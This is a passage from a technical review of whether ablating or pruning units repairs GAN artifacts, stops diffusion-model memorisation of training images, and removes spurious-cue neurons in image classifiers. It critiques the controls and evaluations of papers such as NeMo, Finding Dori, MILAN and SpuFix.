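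They work with single cells of a unit's grid, which they call neurons. A cell's activation rate is the share of random inputs for which its value is positive:

$$R_n=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[I(f_n(z)>0)\big]$$

Here $f_n(z)$ is the value of cell $n$ for input $z$, and $I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The experimenters estimated each rate from 30,000 random inputs. Their method then goes through the chosen layers in order and sets a cell to zero whenever it is positive but has a rate of 0.3 or less. Choosing the cells requires no labels, classifier or retraining.

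Testing the method did require labels, so Choi and colleagues sorted 10,000 StyleGAN2 faces by hand and found 1,300 with artifacts. They compared these with 10,000 real photographs, and the FID without correction was 48.9. The table shows the FID after ablation in different layers.

| Cells set to zero | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layers 0, 1, 3 | Layers 0, 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active for at most 10% of inputs | 48.7 | 46.9 | 41.5 | 40.3 | 38.3 |
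| Active for at most 30% of inputs | 44.9 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Active for at most 50% of inputs | 36.3 | 31.6 | 33.4 | 38.5 | 56.7 |
| Random 30% of active cells | 43.5 | 44.5 | 55.4 | 178.0 | 226.7 |

The best score, 29.6, is a drop of 39%. But ablating one more layer raised the score to 39.2, cancelling half the gain. Raising the cut-off to 50% had a similar effect. In one example, extending the ablation to later layers erased most of the background and changed the person's hairstyle, so those layers evidently use rarely active cells for legitimate detail.

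In the control, zeroing random cells in layer 0 alone unexpectedly lowered the FID from 48.9 to 43.5, slightly more than zeroing the rarely active cells did. Zeroing random cells in layer 1 also helped, but much less than the targeted ablation. An improvement after ablation in these layers is therefore weak evidence that the method found the cause of the artifacts. Perhaps any loss of activity this early makes faces more average, and average faces have fewer defects.

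In layer 3 and in the combinations of layers, the targeted ablation did far better than the random one, but part of this advantage may come from removing fewer cells. If activation rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, cells with rates up to 0.3 would make up only about 9% of the active cells in a typical picture, whereas the random ablation always removed 30%. The share is higher in artifact images, but the paper doesn't report a random ablation that removes the same number of cells as the targeted one.

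The experimenters also chose the best setting on the same 1,300 images they used to report the result. This is unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gain, but a test on a second set of images would show whether the cut-off of 0.3 and the choice of layers also work on new images.

### Did anyone measure the loss of diversity?

A generator could avoid artifacts by producing the same flawless face every time, so researchers often report both precision and recall. Both are measured in the feature space of an existing classifier. Precision is the share of generated images that are close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that are close to generated ones. Low recall means the generator misses much of the variety in real photographs.

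Choi and colleagues generated 50,000 images and compared the 2,000 with the fewest active low-rate cells to the 2,000 with the most. For StyleGAN2 faces, the first group had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.22, and the second had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.48. Images with many active low-rate cells were more often defective but also more varied, and the other five generators they tested showed the same pattern.

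Both groups consist of unrepaired images, however. Zeroing low-rate cells should make pictures more like those in the first group and so reduce diversity, but the paper reports neither precision nor recall after ablation. It does note that a cut-off of 0.5 may remove so much that only the basic components remain.

Rarity is also a poor definition of a defect, because the method can't distinguish unwanted rare features from wanted ones, such as an unusual hat. One of its successes was removing watermarks from generated pictures of cats and churches. Most people would welcome that, but the generator produced watermarks because some of its training photographs have them, so the method removed a rare feature of the data.

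### A score without labels

*An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (Jeong, Han and Choi, 2021) also avoids labels. Jeong and colleagues found that cells in defective regions tend to be active only within a small range of the generator's random inputs. These cells switch off when the input changes slightly, whereas a cell that draws a normal mouth stays active over a wide range.

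To measure this, they change one input number at a time and look for the nearest points on either side where the cell's value reaches zero. They then calculate how sharply the value bends between these points. If $p_r$ and $p_l$ are the distances to the right and left points, with $p_l$ negative, and $s_r$ and $s_l$ are the slopes from the current value to each of them, the curvature is

$$C=\frac{s_r-s_l}{p_r-p_l}$$

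Suppose a cell has the value 2 and drops to zero one step away on both sides. The slopes are −2 and 2, so the curvature is −4/2, or −2. If the zeros were ten steps away, it would be only −0.02. The method averages the curvature over all the input numbers.

Jeong and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why sharply peaked cells are associated with artifacts. If a cell makes pictures look fake, training on the discriminator's feedback reduces the cell's activity for the inputs that produced those pictures, and the range of inputs that activate it shrinks. If some of that range remains when training ends, the cell can still spoil an occasional picture. Jeong and colleagues derive this for the original, simple form of GAN and describe the underlying reason as an open question. The explanation would also fit Choi and colleagues' finding, since a cell with a small active range will rarely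 be active.

For the repair, they took the 1,000 images with the most sharply peaked cells out of 10,000 and weakened 100 units with the formula used in sequential correction. They measured the effect with the Realism Score, which rates each image by how close it is to real photographs. The score rose for all four StyleGAN2 generators, most clearly for faces (from 1.069 to 1.097) and hardly at all for horses (from 1.053 to 1.054). For Progressive GAN, it rose slightly for faces but fell for bedrooms and churches. Tousi and colleagues had their greatest success on churches, so the outcome depends on the generator, the choice of units and the way the result is measured.

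The corrected StyleGAN2 faces had higher Realism Scores than randomly selected ones, which averaged 1.075. This may partly mean that the faces became more ordinary, because the groups with higher Realism Scores in Choi and colleagues' comparison were also less diverse. Jeong and colleagues report no random-unit control, even though random ablation in early layers of StyleGAN2 had also improved Choi and colleagues' results.

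### Correcting a unit only when it misbehaves

Tousi and colleagues use one list of units for all pictures from a Progressive GAN, and Choi and colleagues' list of rarely active cells is also fixed. Jeong and colleagues calculate their score separately for each image but always weaken the same number of units. Song, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Proliferation*, correct a unit only in images where its activity is abnormal. They based this method on a diagnosis of StyleGAN2's design.

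The first StyleGAN often produced blobs that looked like water droplets. According to De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, its designers traced these to a step that normalised each channel, and they changed the architecture in StyleGAN2 to adjust the filter weights instead. This change assumes that channels already have a standard spread of values, but Song and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. A channel with abnormally large values can then dominate the sums in the next layer, which produces more channels that resemble it, until a few features dominate the whole image.

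They tested this diagnosis in both directions. Zeroing one such channel in layer 3 reduced the artifact, and inserting the abnormal features into a good picture produced a similar artifact. GAN Dissection had only switched its artifact units off, so this is better evidence that the features cause the artifacts, although it consists of example pictures rather than a count.

For the repair, they estimate each channel's usual mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from about 3,000 images. In a new image, a channel $x$ gets the risk score

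$$r=\frac{|\mathrm{mean}(x)-\mu|}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

If $r$ is above 2, the method divides the channel by $2r$. A channel five standard deviations from its usual mean therefore shrinks to a tenth of its size, while the same channel stays unchanged in images where $r$ is 2 or less. Generating an image this way takes about five times as long.

Song and colleagues compared their method with the truncation trick, a standard technique that improves StyleGAN pictures by moving each input towards the average. Truncation removed the glasses from one face, whereas rescaling the channels kept them. They also plotted precision and recall after the repair, which Choi and colleagues hadn't done. Both methods raised precision and lowered recall, but over the useful range of settings, rescaling lost less recall for the same precision.

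This is the most direct evidence on the trade-off, and it indicates that even selective correction reduces diversity to some extent. The FID results are less informative because the tables contain no FID for the untouched generator. They show only that rescaling scored better than truncation on all three StyleGAN2 generators, for example 11.91 against 12.56 on faces. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still remove useful features and slightly change good pictures.

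### Is anyone testing this on current generators?

Little work since 2025 has removed units to repair artifacts in GANs. In the nearest experiment, from *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) removed normal content from a small face generator. They chose this simple network over StyleGAN. To measure what each filter contributes to every pixel, they switched off many combinations of filters and averaged the effect of adding each filter back. They then grouped filters with similar effects and zeroed whole groups.

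When Dixit and colleagues removed the group for brown hair, the generator drew blond people, and when they removed the group for teeth, it drew smiles with closed lips. But when they removed the groups for eyes and teeth together, a strange dark shape appeared where the eyes should have been. They suggest that eyes, unlike hair and smiles, have no easy substitute. If so, removing an artifact unit is safest where the generator can draw something plausible instead, such as plain wall in place of a stain. A distorted eye would be harder to repair this way, because the face must still have an eye.

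Recent work on text-to-image models also intervenes on selected neurons, but usually to stop a model from drawing something it draws well. *OrthoEraser* (2026) cut detections of sensitive content from 646 to 5. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) found that pictures matched ordinary prompts less well when the selected neurons' weights were simply zeroed than when its full method was used.

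GANs still produce artifacts, so that doesn't explain the lack of recent tests. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes very frequent geometric errors in the glasses that StyleGAN3 generates, along with melded teeth and faulty hair. These defects are easy to spot if one knows where to look, even though StyleGAN3 does well on FID. Because a good FID doesn't rule out the kind of mistake that unit removal is meant to repair, a test on current models would have to count the defects directly.

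## Does removing neurons stop diffusion models from copying training images?

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduce a training photograph almost pixel for pixel, which researchers call memorisation. This can expose private pictures or infringe copyright. Unlike a smear, a copied picture may have no visible flaws, so a viewer who doesn't know the original won't notice anything wrong.

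Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its training adds random noise to pictures, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, each time removing part of the noise it predicts. Different starting noise, set by a number called the seed, normally leads to different pictures. The prompt enters as a text embedding, which a separate text encoder computes and which contains a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. The noise-predicting network reads the embedding in its cross-attention layers, which compute

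$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the picture, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is a scaling factor. At each position in the picture, the match between the query and the keys determines how much weight each word gets, and the layer passes on the weighted average of the words' values. If a position gives "cat" a weight of 0.9 and "sofa" 0.1, it receives mostly the value of "cat". Setting a neuron in the value layer to zero removes one entry from every word's value but doesn't change how much weight each word gets in that layer.

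### From 500 prompts to a few neurons

In *Finding NeMo* (2024), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for memorisation in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 prompts that other researchers had identified as memorised. They measured copying with SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images, which scores near-identical pictures close to 1. They classed a prompt as verbatim memorised if at least one of ten generated pictures scored above 0.7 against the training image. They classed the rest as template memorised, meaning that the model reproduces only part of the image, such as the shape of a phone case but not its pattern.

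To test quickly whether a prompt still triggers copying, the NeMo method runs only the first denoising step for ten seeds and subtracts the starting noise from the network's prediction. For a memorised prompt, the results look alike across seeds and already resemble the final picture. NeMo compares these results in pairs with SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, and treats a prompt as memorised if the highest score exceeds 0.428. This threshold is one standard deviation above the mean for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

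The search covers the attention value layers in the first half of the network and in its middle block. Hintersdorf and colleagues chose these layers after switching off others. Removing whole attention key layers often produced images that didn't match the prompt, and the model still copied training images even with half of the neurons in a convolutional layer switched off.

For each memorised prompt, NeMo compares every neuron's average absolute activity $a$ with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ordinary prompts:

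$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The method first zeroes neurons whose $z$ is above 5 in absolute value. If the similarity across seeds is still above a threshold, it lowers the $z$ cutoff by 0.25, adds the most active neurons in each layer and tries again. Once copying stops, it switches the candidates back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time. It keeps a neuron as a candidate only if switching it back on raises the similarity above the threshold again. This step reduces the median number of candidates from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim prompts, and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts.

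The final test is good evidence that each listed neuron contributes to the copying, at least while the others are off. It doesn't show that the list is unique, because if switching off either of two neurons alone would stop the copying, NeMo drops whichever one it checks first from the list.

### What happened when the neurons were off

Ablation stopped most verbatim copying, and the pictures still matched their prompts. The table shows median scores for verbatim prompts. CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, measures how well each picture matches its prompt. The experimenters ran this test with different seeds from those used to select the neurons.

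| Change | Similarity to the training image | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Random neurons set to zero | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| NeMo neurons reduced to 50% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NeMo neurons reduced to 25% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| NeMo neurons set to zero | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Four random words or word fragments added to the prompt | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The random control used the same number of neurons from the same layers, and the experimenters repeated it five times. As in GAN Dissection, the random neurons weren't matched for activity. NeMo's test of switching neurons back on partly makes up for this, since it discards many unusually active neurons that turn out not to matter.

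Switching off a single neuron stopped the copying for 28 verbatim prompts, and switching off five or fewer stopped it for two-thirds of all verbatim prompts. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Template memorisation was harder to remove. About a third of those prompts involved 50 or more neurons, and a few still produced copies with over 100 switched off.

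To check for side effects, Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off up to 750 of the neurons at once and generated pictures for ordinary captions. FID barely changed, and removing random neurons had a similar effect. This test could easily miss damage to rare subjects. If the podcast neuron also helps draw new podcast covers, testing on everyday photographs will hardly reveal the loss. NeMo also produces false positives. It found no neurons for 442 of 500 ordinary prompts, but a median of 62 for the other 58.

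Adding a few random words to the prompt worked about as well as removing neurons, so the advantage of removal is that it's permanent. Anyone who downloads a model can turn off a filter that edits prompts, but neurons the developer deleted stay deleted. This only helps if the model can't reproduce the training image in some other way.

### The edited model could still produce the copies

The whole NeMo team later took part in a study that challenged their first conclusion. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, tested NeMo alongside a second method, from Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*. The second method adapts a pruning technique called Wanda and deletes individual weights instead of whole neurons. It works in the feed-forward layers, where the score of weight $W_{ij}$ is

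$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert Z_j\rVert_2$$

Here $\lVert Z_j\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the input that the weight multiplies, measured on memorised prompts. The method deletes a weight if its score is in the top 1% of its row and higher than its score for an empty prompt. The weights selected for different groups of memorised prompts largely overlapped, so Chavhan and colleagues concluded that memorised images share a small set of weights.

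Earlier tests of both methods used the original prompts. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for other text embeddings, which needn't correspond to any written prompt, that would make the edited model reproduce a known training image. The search requires that image and full access to the model, so it tests whether the model has retained a known image and doesn't discover unknown ones. The team counted an image as copied if at least one of ten generated pictures scored above 0.7.

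| Model and method | Copied with the original prompt | Copied after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Even before the search, Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced a fifth of the images after NeMo had removed the neurons it selected. The earlier median of 0.09 did not reveal these cases because it describes a typical picture, and a model that copies an image once in ten attempts still leaks it. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that many memorised prompts give varied pictures, only some of which are copies.

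A sufficiently long search can make the model draw any picture, including ones it never saw in training, so the result depends on a control with non-memorised images. With the same limited search, Kowalczuk and colleagues reproduced at most 2% of these images, and reliably reproducing them took a search about ten times as long. The gap is convincing for verbatim copies, but the result for template memorisation is weaker. When they compared only the foreground of each picture, the search recovered 35% of the images after NeMo, compared with 7% of the non-memorised images.

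To test whether an unusual prompt could recover the images, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran an existing attack that searches for written prompts. It recovered nothing from the pruned models, so pruning may be useful protection for a service that accepts only text. It is much weaker protection for models that anyone can download, and those are the models for which Hintersdorf and colleagues proposed a permanent repair.

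### Is memorisation local?

NeMo provides good evidence that copying is local in the sense that a particular prompt triggers it through a few neurons. Kowalczuk and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that the image itself is stored in a small part of the network, so that deleting this part would erase it. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already written that the neurons they identified trigger the copying while other parts of the network carry it out.

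The best evidence against the stronger claim comes from repeated pruning. Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the neurons NeMo identified, found new embeddings that restored the copies, ran NeMo on those embeddings and pruned again. After five rounds, the search for new embeddings still recovered 99% of the images. The experiment tested pruning only in the layers that NeMo examines.

They also found that the embeddings that trigger a given image are scattered widely. For one image, all 100 searches from random starting points found an embedding that triggered it. The network's activity differed about as much between these 100 embeddings as between prompts for 100 different memorised images. The lists of weights to prune also varied between embeddings for the same image. Wanda's lists had an average overlap (IoU) below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's overlap was above 0.8 in all layers but the first,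 but this is misleading because the calculation counts a layer where NeMo selects nothing as perfect agreement.

These observations are weaker evidence about where the image is stored, because many different inputs could lead to the same stored picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues similarly suggest that an embedding only has to steer the network towards the memorised internal state. They compared activity at the first denoising step, so different inputs might still activate the same units later. Testing this would require comparing activity throughout generation and then ablating any units shared by the inputs that reproduce the image.

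Heavier pruning can stop the copying, but it also makes the model's other images much worse. When Kowalczuk and colleagues used Wanda to delete 1% of the weights, the search recovered 73% of verbatim images. It recovered 32% when they deleted 3% of the weights, and only 1% when they deleted 10%. But FID worsened from 14.4 for the intact model to 20.4 at 3% and 37.3 at 10%. Pruning also damaged images for prompts similar to the memorised ones. For example, pruning for a podcast cover with a businesswoman on it damaged new pictures of businesswomen, so the weights that help to reproduce the cover evidently help to generate other images too.

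Newer studies haven't settled the question. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) selects attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and reports that they contain 61.4% of the neurons NeMo identifies, or 77.1% in the earliest layers. This is some evidence that the two methods find the same route from prompt to image. The strength of that evidence depends on how many heads the method selects, since a random half of the heads would contain about half of the neurons. The overlap also doesn't show that other embeddings would fail to trigger copying.

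*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes memorisation mainly to the text embeddings. If that's right, NeMo may work because the embeddings enter the network through the value layers, and not because the pictures are stored there. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) prunes the attention heads that contribute least when there is little noise left, then fine-tunes the model. This is meant to leave too little capacity for memorising, so the method, unlike NeMo, doesn't need to find the units responsible.

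### Retraining the whole network

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose adjusting all the weights. They first generate substitute pictures that have the same subject and style as the memorised image but aren't copies. They then train the model to draw these substitutes when it receives an embedding that would otherwise produce the copy, and they search for new embeddings of this kind as the model changes. They also train it on ordinary captioned pictures to help preserve its other abilities. The substitutes come from a model pruned with NeMo, so the method still uses ablation, though not as the final repair.

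Five passes over 112 verbatim images took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor, and afterward the search recovered 2% of them, compared with 6% for Stable Diffusion 2.0. FID improved slightly for version 1.4, from 14.4 to 13.6. A variant that uses less compute by training only small added matrices didn't fully prevent copying, which fits the view that the repair has to change much of the network.

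This repair is limited too, because it works best against searches no stronger than those used in training. A search twice as long, starting from random embeddings, recovered 29% of the images. A search of that length also reproduced 8% of non-memorised images, but it started from their own prompts, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Training against the longer search reduced the 29% to 5%.

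The better FID was also misleading. Kowalczuk and colleagues used PickScore, an automatic measure of picture quality, to rank five versions of the model from best to worst. The average rank was 2.61 for the unedited model, 2.97 for NeMo, 3.19 for the retrained model and 3.49 for Wanda. By this measure, retraining, the lasting repair, initially did more harm than NeMo. An extra round of training on 80,000 ordinary pictures improved the retrained model's rank to 2.74, and the search still recovered only 3% of the images.

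### Does removing a whole concept last?

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) used a similar pruning method to remove entire concepts, such as a painter's style, a type of object or nudity. This goal differs from preventing copying, since a model that stops copying one photograph of a car should still be able to draw cars. But the results show that a repair can work much better on ordinary prompts than on prompts designed to defeat it.

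On a standard set of 4,703 prompts, the number that produced nudity fell from 796 to 47, but an attack that alters the prompts still succeeded 64.8% of the time. The same attack rarely restored Van Gogh's style, which a classifier ranked first for only 2% of the attacked prompts, and it never restored garbage trucks. How well the removal withstands attack therefore depends heavily on the concept. A failed attack with written prompts doesn't prove that a concept has been erased, because such an attack also failed on the models from which Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered copies of training images.

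The side effects resemble those in GANs. Removing English springer spaniels also removed a few related dog breeds, and removing the weights associated with one gender sometimes removed the person from the picture. Pruning artistic styles raised FID on everyday scenes from 14.5 to 16.9.

### What about malformed hands?

Diffusion models also produce visible defects, and malformed hands are the best known. *HandRefiner* (2023) reports that they occur in both small and large versions of Stable Diffusion. It redraws the hand without changing the rest of the picture. *HandCraft* (2024) likewise detects a malformed hand, then creates a template with the correct shape and depth to guide the redrawing.

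Both methods correct the finished picture without identifying units in the generator that cause the defect. Ablating such units might not work well even if someone found them, because hands, like the eyes in Dixit and colleagues' face generator, have no easy substitute.

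## Can neurons that detect a spurious cue be removed from a classifier?

Removing units is easier to test in a classifier than in a generator, because every test image has a correct label. If a classifier relies on a spurious cue, experimenters can show it images in which the cue points to the wrong class and count its mistakes before and after removing the units. They first have to find the neurons that detect the cue, and network dissection can do this only if the cue is on its list of concepts. Work on classifiers usually calls every unit a neuron, including the channels of convolutional layers.

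### Describing a neuron in words

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method for generating a short English description of each neuron. It takes the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where the activity is in the neuron's top 1%. A captioning model then generates candidate descriptions of what these regions have in common. To train this model, the team showed online workers similar image sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks and collected three descriptions per unit.

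The most probable description is often too vague, since "objects" fits almost anything. MILAN therefore scores each candidate description $d$ by

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

Here $p(d\mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe the marked regions $E$ as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that they would use $d$ regardless of the neuron. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "splashes of water" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.0001, respectively. With MILAN's setting of $\lambda=0.2$, the scores are −1.70 and −0.97, so it outputs "splashes of water". A much larger $\lambda$ tends to produce clumsy phrases because it also penalises common words such as "the".

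MILAN's descriptions are often wrong. It described a neuron that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as detecting noodle dishes. For a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes, and for one that responded to crowds, it described the athletes nearby. On four networks that the captioning model had not trained on, its descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity in meaning to human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for network dissection. The human descriptions agreed with each other even less, at 0.17 to 0.27, so part of the disagreement arises because the same pictures can be described in many ways.

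Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) reported a less favourable result in *CoSy*, where they tested whether descriptions predict what a neuron responds to. They generated pictures from each description and measured how often the neuron responded more strongly to them than to ordinary photographs. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 on six networks, where guessing would give 0.5, and two other methods scored between 0.73 and 0.96. The test is somewhat unfair to MILAN, which often produces abstract descriptions, such as "white areas", that an image generator can't draw well. Still, its descriptions are a weak basis for deciding which neurons to delete unless a further test confirms them.

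### Removing neurons that read captions

Hernandez and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to rely on captions. They took ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 training images per class. They stamped the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of these images and trained a ResNet18 from scratch. The test set contained 100 images per class, each stamped with a random class name that was usually wrong.

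The classifier reached 69.9% accuracy on images without the cue but only 58.8% on the misleading ones. A repair that completely removed its reliance on captions should raise accuracy on the misleading images to about 69.9%, a gain of 11.1 points.

MILAN used the word "text", "word" or "letter" to describe 300 of the 1,024 units. The experimenters ranked these 300 and set them to zero one after another. The table shows the results on the misleading test set.

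| Units set to zero | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 0% |
| Units ranked without descriptions | below 59.8% | below 9% |
| 8 text units, number chosen without misleading images | 61.9% | 28% |
| 13 text units, number chosen on the misleading test set | 63.7% | 44% |

The 28% is a fairer estimate of what the method could achieve in practice. Stopping at 13 units means picking the point with the best accuracy on the misleading images, so the repair is tuned on the same data used to evaluate it. Someone without such images needs another stopping rule. Hernandez and colleagues stopped at eight, the largest number of removals before accuracy on ordinary validation images started to fall permanently.

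The comparison without descriptions is a good control because it ranked all 1,024 units by the same procedure and removed them in that order, but ignored MILAN's descriptions. It gained less than one point, which indicates that the descriptions contributed most of the improvement, despite their errors. However, the experiment used one trained network and 1,000 test images, so the 4.9-point gain amounts to 49 more correct answers. The paper also doesn't report the edited classifier's accuracy on photographs without captions, which would show directly whether removing units damaged its ability to recognise objects.

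### Why did most of the text neurons stay?

The best result left 287 of the 300 text neurons in place, partly because of how the experimenters ranked them. They removed each text neuron on its own, measured how much accuracy fell on the validation images, then deleted the neurons in order, starting with those whose removal lowered accuracy the least. This order is meant to protect neurons that the classifier needs.

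But the validation images came from the same source as the training images, so half of them had captions and every caption was correct. A neuron that recognises captions well raises validation accuracy. Suppose one neuron recognises the word "truck" and adds two points to accuracy by letting the classifier take the label from the caption, while another responds weakly to letters and adds nothing. The ranking places the weak neuron first for removal and the "truck" neuron later, even though the "truck" neuron would do more harm when the captions are wrong.

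The stopping rule has the same problem. A classifier that no longer uses captions should do worse on images with correct captions, so some loss of validation accuracy is a sign that the repair is working. The rule treats this loss as damage and stops the repair. A validation set without captions would have avoided both problems, and it would have been easy to make because the experimenters had added the captions themselves. For a natural cue, making one would require finding photographs without the cue.

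Deleting all 300 neurons, 29% of the units that MILAN described, would probably have been unsafe even with a better ranking. Accuracy on the misleading images peaked at 13 deleted neurons and then fell. MILAN's descriptions cover only a neuron's strongest responses, and a neuron that responds most to letters may also help detect thin lines or sharp corners in objects. Such mixed units are a main reason researchers have tried removing features learned by sparse autoencoders, or whole attention heads, instead of neurons.

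### Finding cues in natural photographs

Hernandez and colleagues knew which cue to look for because they had added it. For an ordinary classifier, someone has to discover the cues first. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this in *Salient ImageNet* by asking people to label neurons as core if they responded to part of the object, or spurious if they responded to something that often appears with the object.

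Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes in an image. The neurons of such robust models tend to match things people can recognise. For each class, they multiplied each last-layer neuron's average activity by its weight for that class, and kept the five neurons with the highest values. Five online workers then looked at the images that activated each neuron most, with the active regions highlighted, and judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

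The study examined five neurons for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 class-neuron pairs. Workers labelled 160 of these pairs as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For space bars, miniskirts and seat belts, all five neurons were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes.

Singla and Feizi also checked whether the spurious neurons respond to the same thing at lower activity. For each neuron, they took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and had workers compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers agreed that both sets showed the same thing. The 65 images are only about 5% of the class, and the check doesn't cover images of other classes.

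To test whether other classifiers use these cues, they added noise to the highlighted regions. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, whereas noise in a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. This is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the surroundings to recognise drakes, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

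Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet diagnoses spurious cues but doesn't repair the classifier, since they changed the images and left the network intact. Their labels also don't directly give a list of neurons to delete, because the labelled neurons belong to the robust model, not to the standard one that failed on drakes. The 1,000 classes also share 2,048 neurons, so the same neuron can be spurious for one class and core for another. For example, a neuron that detects water might mislead the classifier about ducks but be essential for recognising a fountain.

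### Cancelling a combination of neurons

SpuFix avoids the problem of shared neurons by changing the score of one class at a time. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Spurious Features Everywhere* for harmful cues, which they define strictly as cues that alone make the classifier predict the class. For example, several ImageNet classifiers label a picture of a bird feeder with no bird in it as a hummingbird.

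The score for a class is a sum in which each last-layer neuron contributes its activity multiplied by its weight for the class. Neuhaus and colleagues recorded these contributions for all training images of the class and applied principal component analysis, which finds combinations of neurons whose contributions vary together. If some hummingbird pictures contain a feeder, the neurons that respond to parts of the feeder will tend to rise together and form a component. The score $f_k(x)$ of class $k$ for image $x$ can then be written as

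$$f_k(x)=c_k+\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

where $c_k$ is a constant and $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$. SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the components that people labelled as spurious, the set $S_k$:

$$f_k^{\mathrm{SpuFix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),0\}$$

Suppose a picture of an empty feeder gets a hummingbird score of 12, 5 points of which come from the feeder component, and the next-best class scores 9. SpuFix subtracts those 5 points, which lowers the hummingbird score to 7, so the classifier no longer predicts "hummingbird". SpuFix leaves the neurons on and the scores of all other classes unchanged, so it is more selective than ablation, which would remove a neuron's contribution to every class.

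Finding the components took about 13 hours of human work. The method selected ten components for each class. For each component, a researcher looked at the five training images with the highest contribution and at an image generated to maximise the component. A second person checked the components marked as spurious, which left 322 in 233 classes.

Using combinations of neurons also revealed cues that single neurons had missed. The five most important neurons for hummingbirds in Singla and Feizi's model responded to similar pictures, and none revealed the feeder as a cue, even though it was fully visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. Principal components don't overlap in this way because each one must capture variation that the others don't.

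To measure the effect, Neuhaus and colleagues took 100 cues and collected, for each one, 75 photographs that showed the cue but not the class. They computed how well the classifier's probability for the class separated examples of the class from these photographs. A score of 1 means perfect separation.

| Classifier | Separation before | Separation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
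| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on more classes | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

SpuFix improved the robust ResNet-50 most, the network whose components people had labelled. It closed 36% of the gap to perfect separation there, but only 8% for the ordinary ConvNeXt-L. To transfer the repair to another classifier, the method uses the combination of last-layer neurons that varies most closely with the original component across the training images. The match is imperfect, and the new classifier may also rely on spurious cues of its own.

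Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, raised ConvNeXt-L's separation from 0.803 to 0.910, a much larger improvement than SpuFix produced. A likely reason is that some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags, are classes in the larger collection, so a network can learn to recognize them as separate objects.

The large gain for the robust ResNet-50 comes partly from how the test photographs were chosen. Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million images for those in which the spurious component contributed most to the score, and SpuFix then subtracts that contribution. The test shows that the component affects the prediction. Photographs chosen by a person without using the component would give a fairer estimate of the gain. The results for other classifiers are less affected, though two of the four networks used to select the photographs also had to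 predict the wrong class. The main results include no control that cancels randomly chosen components.

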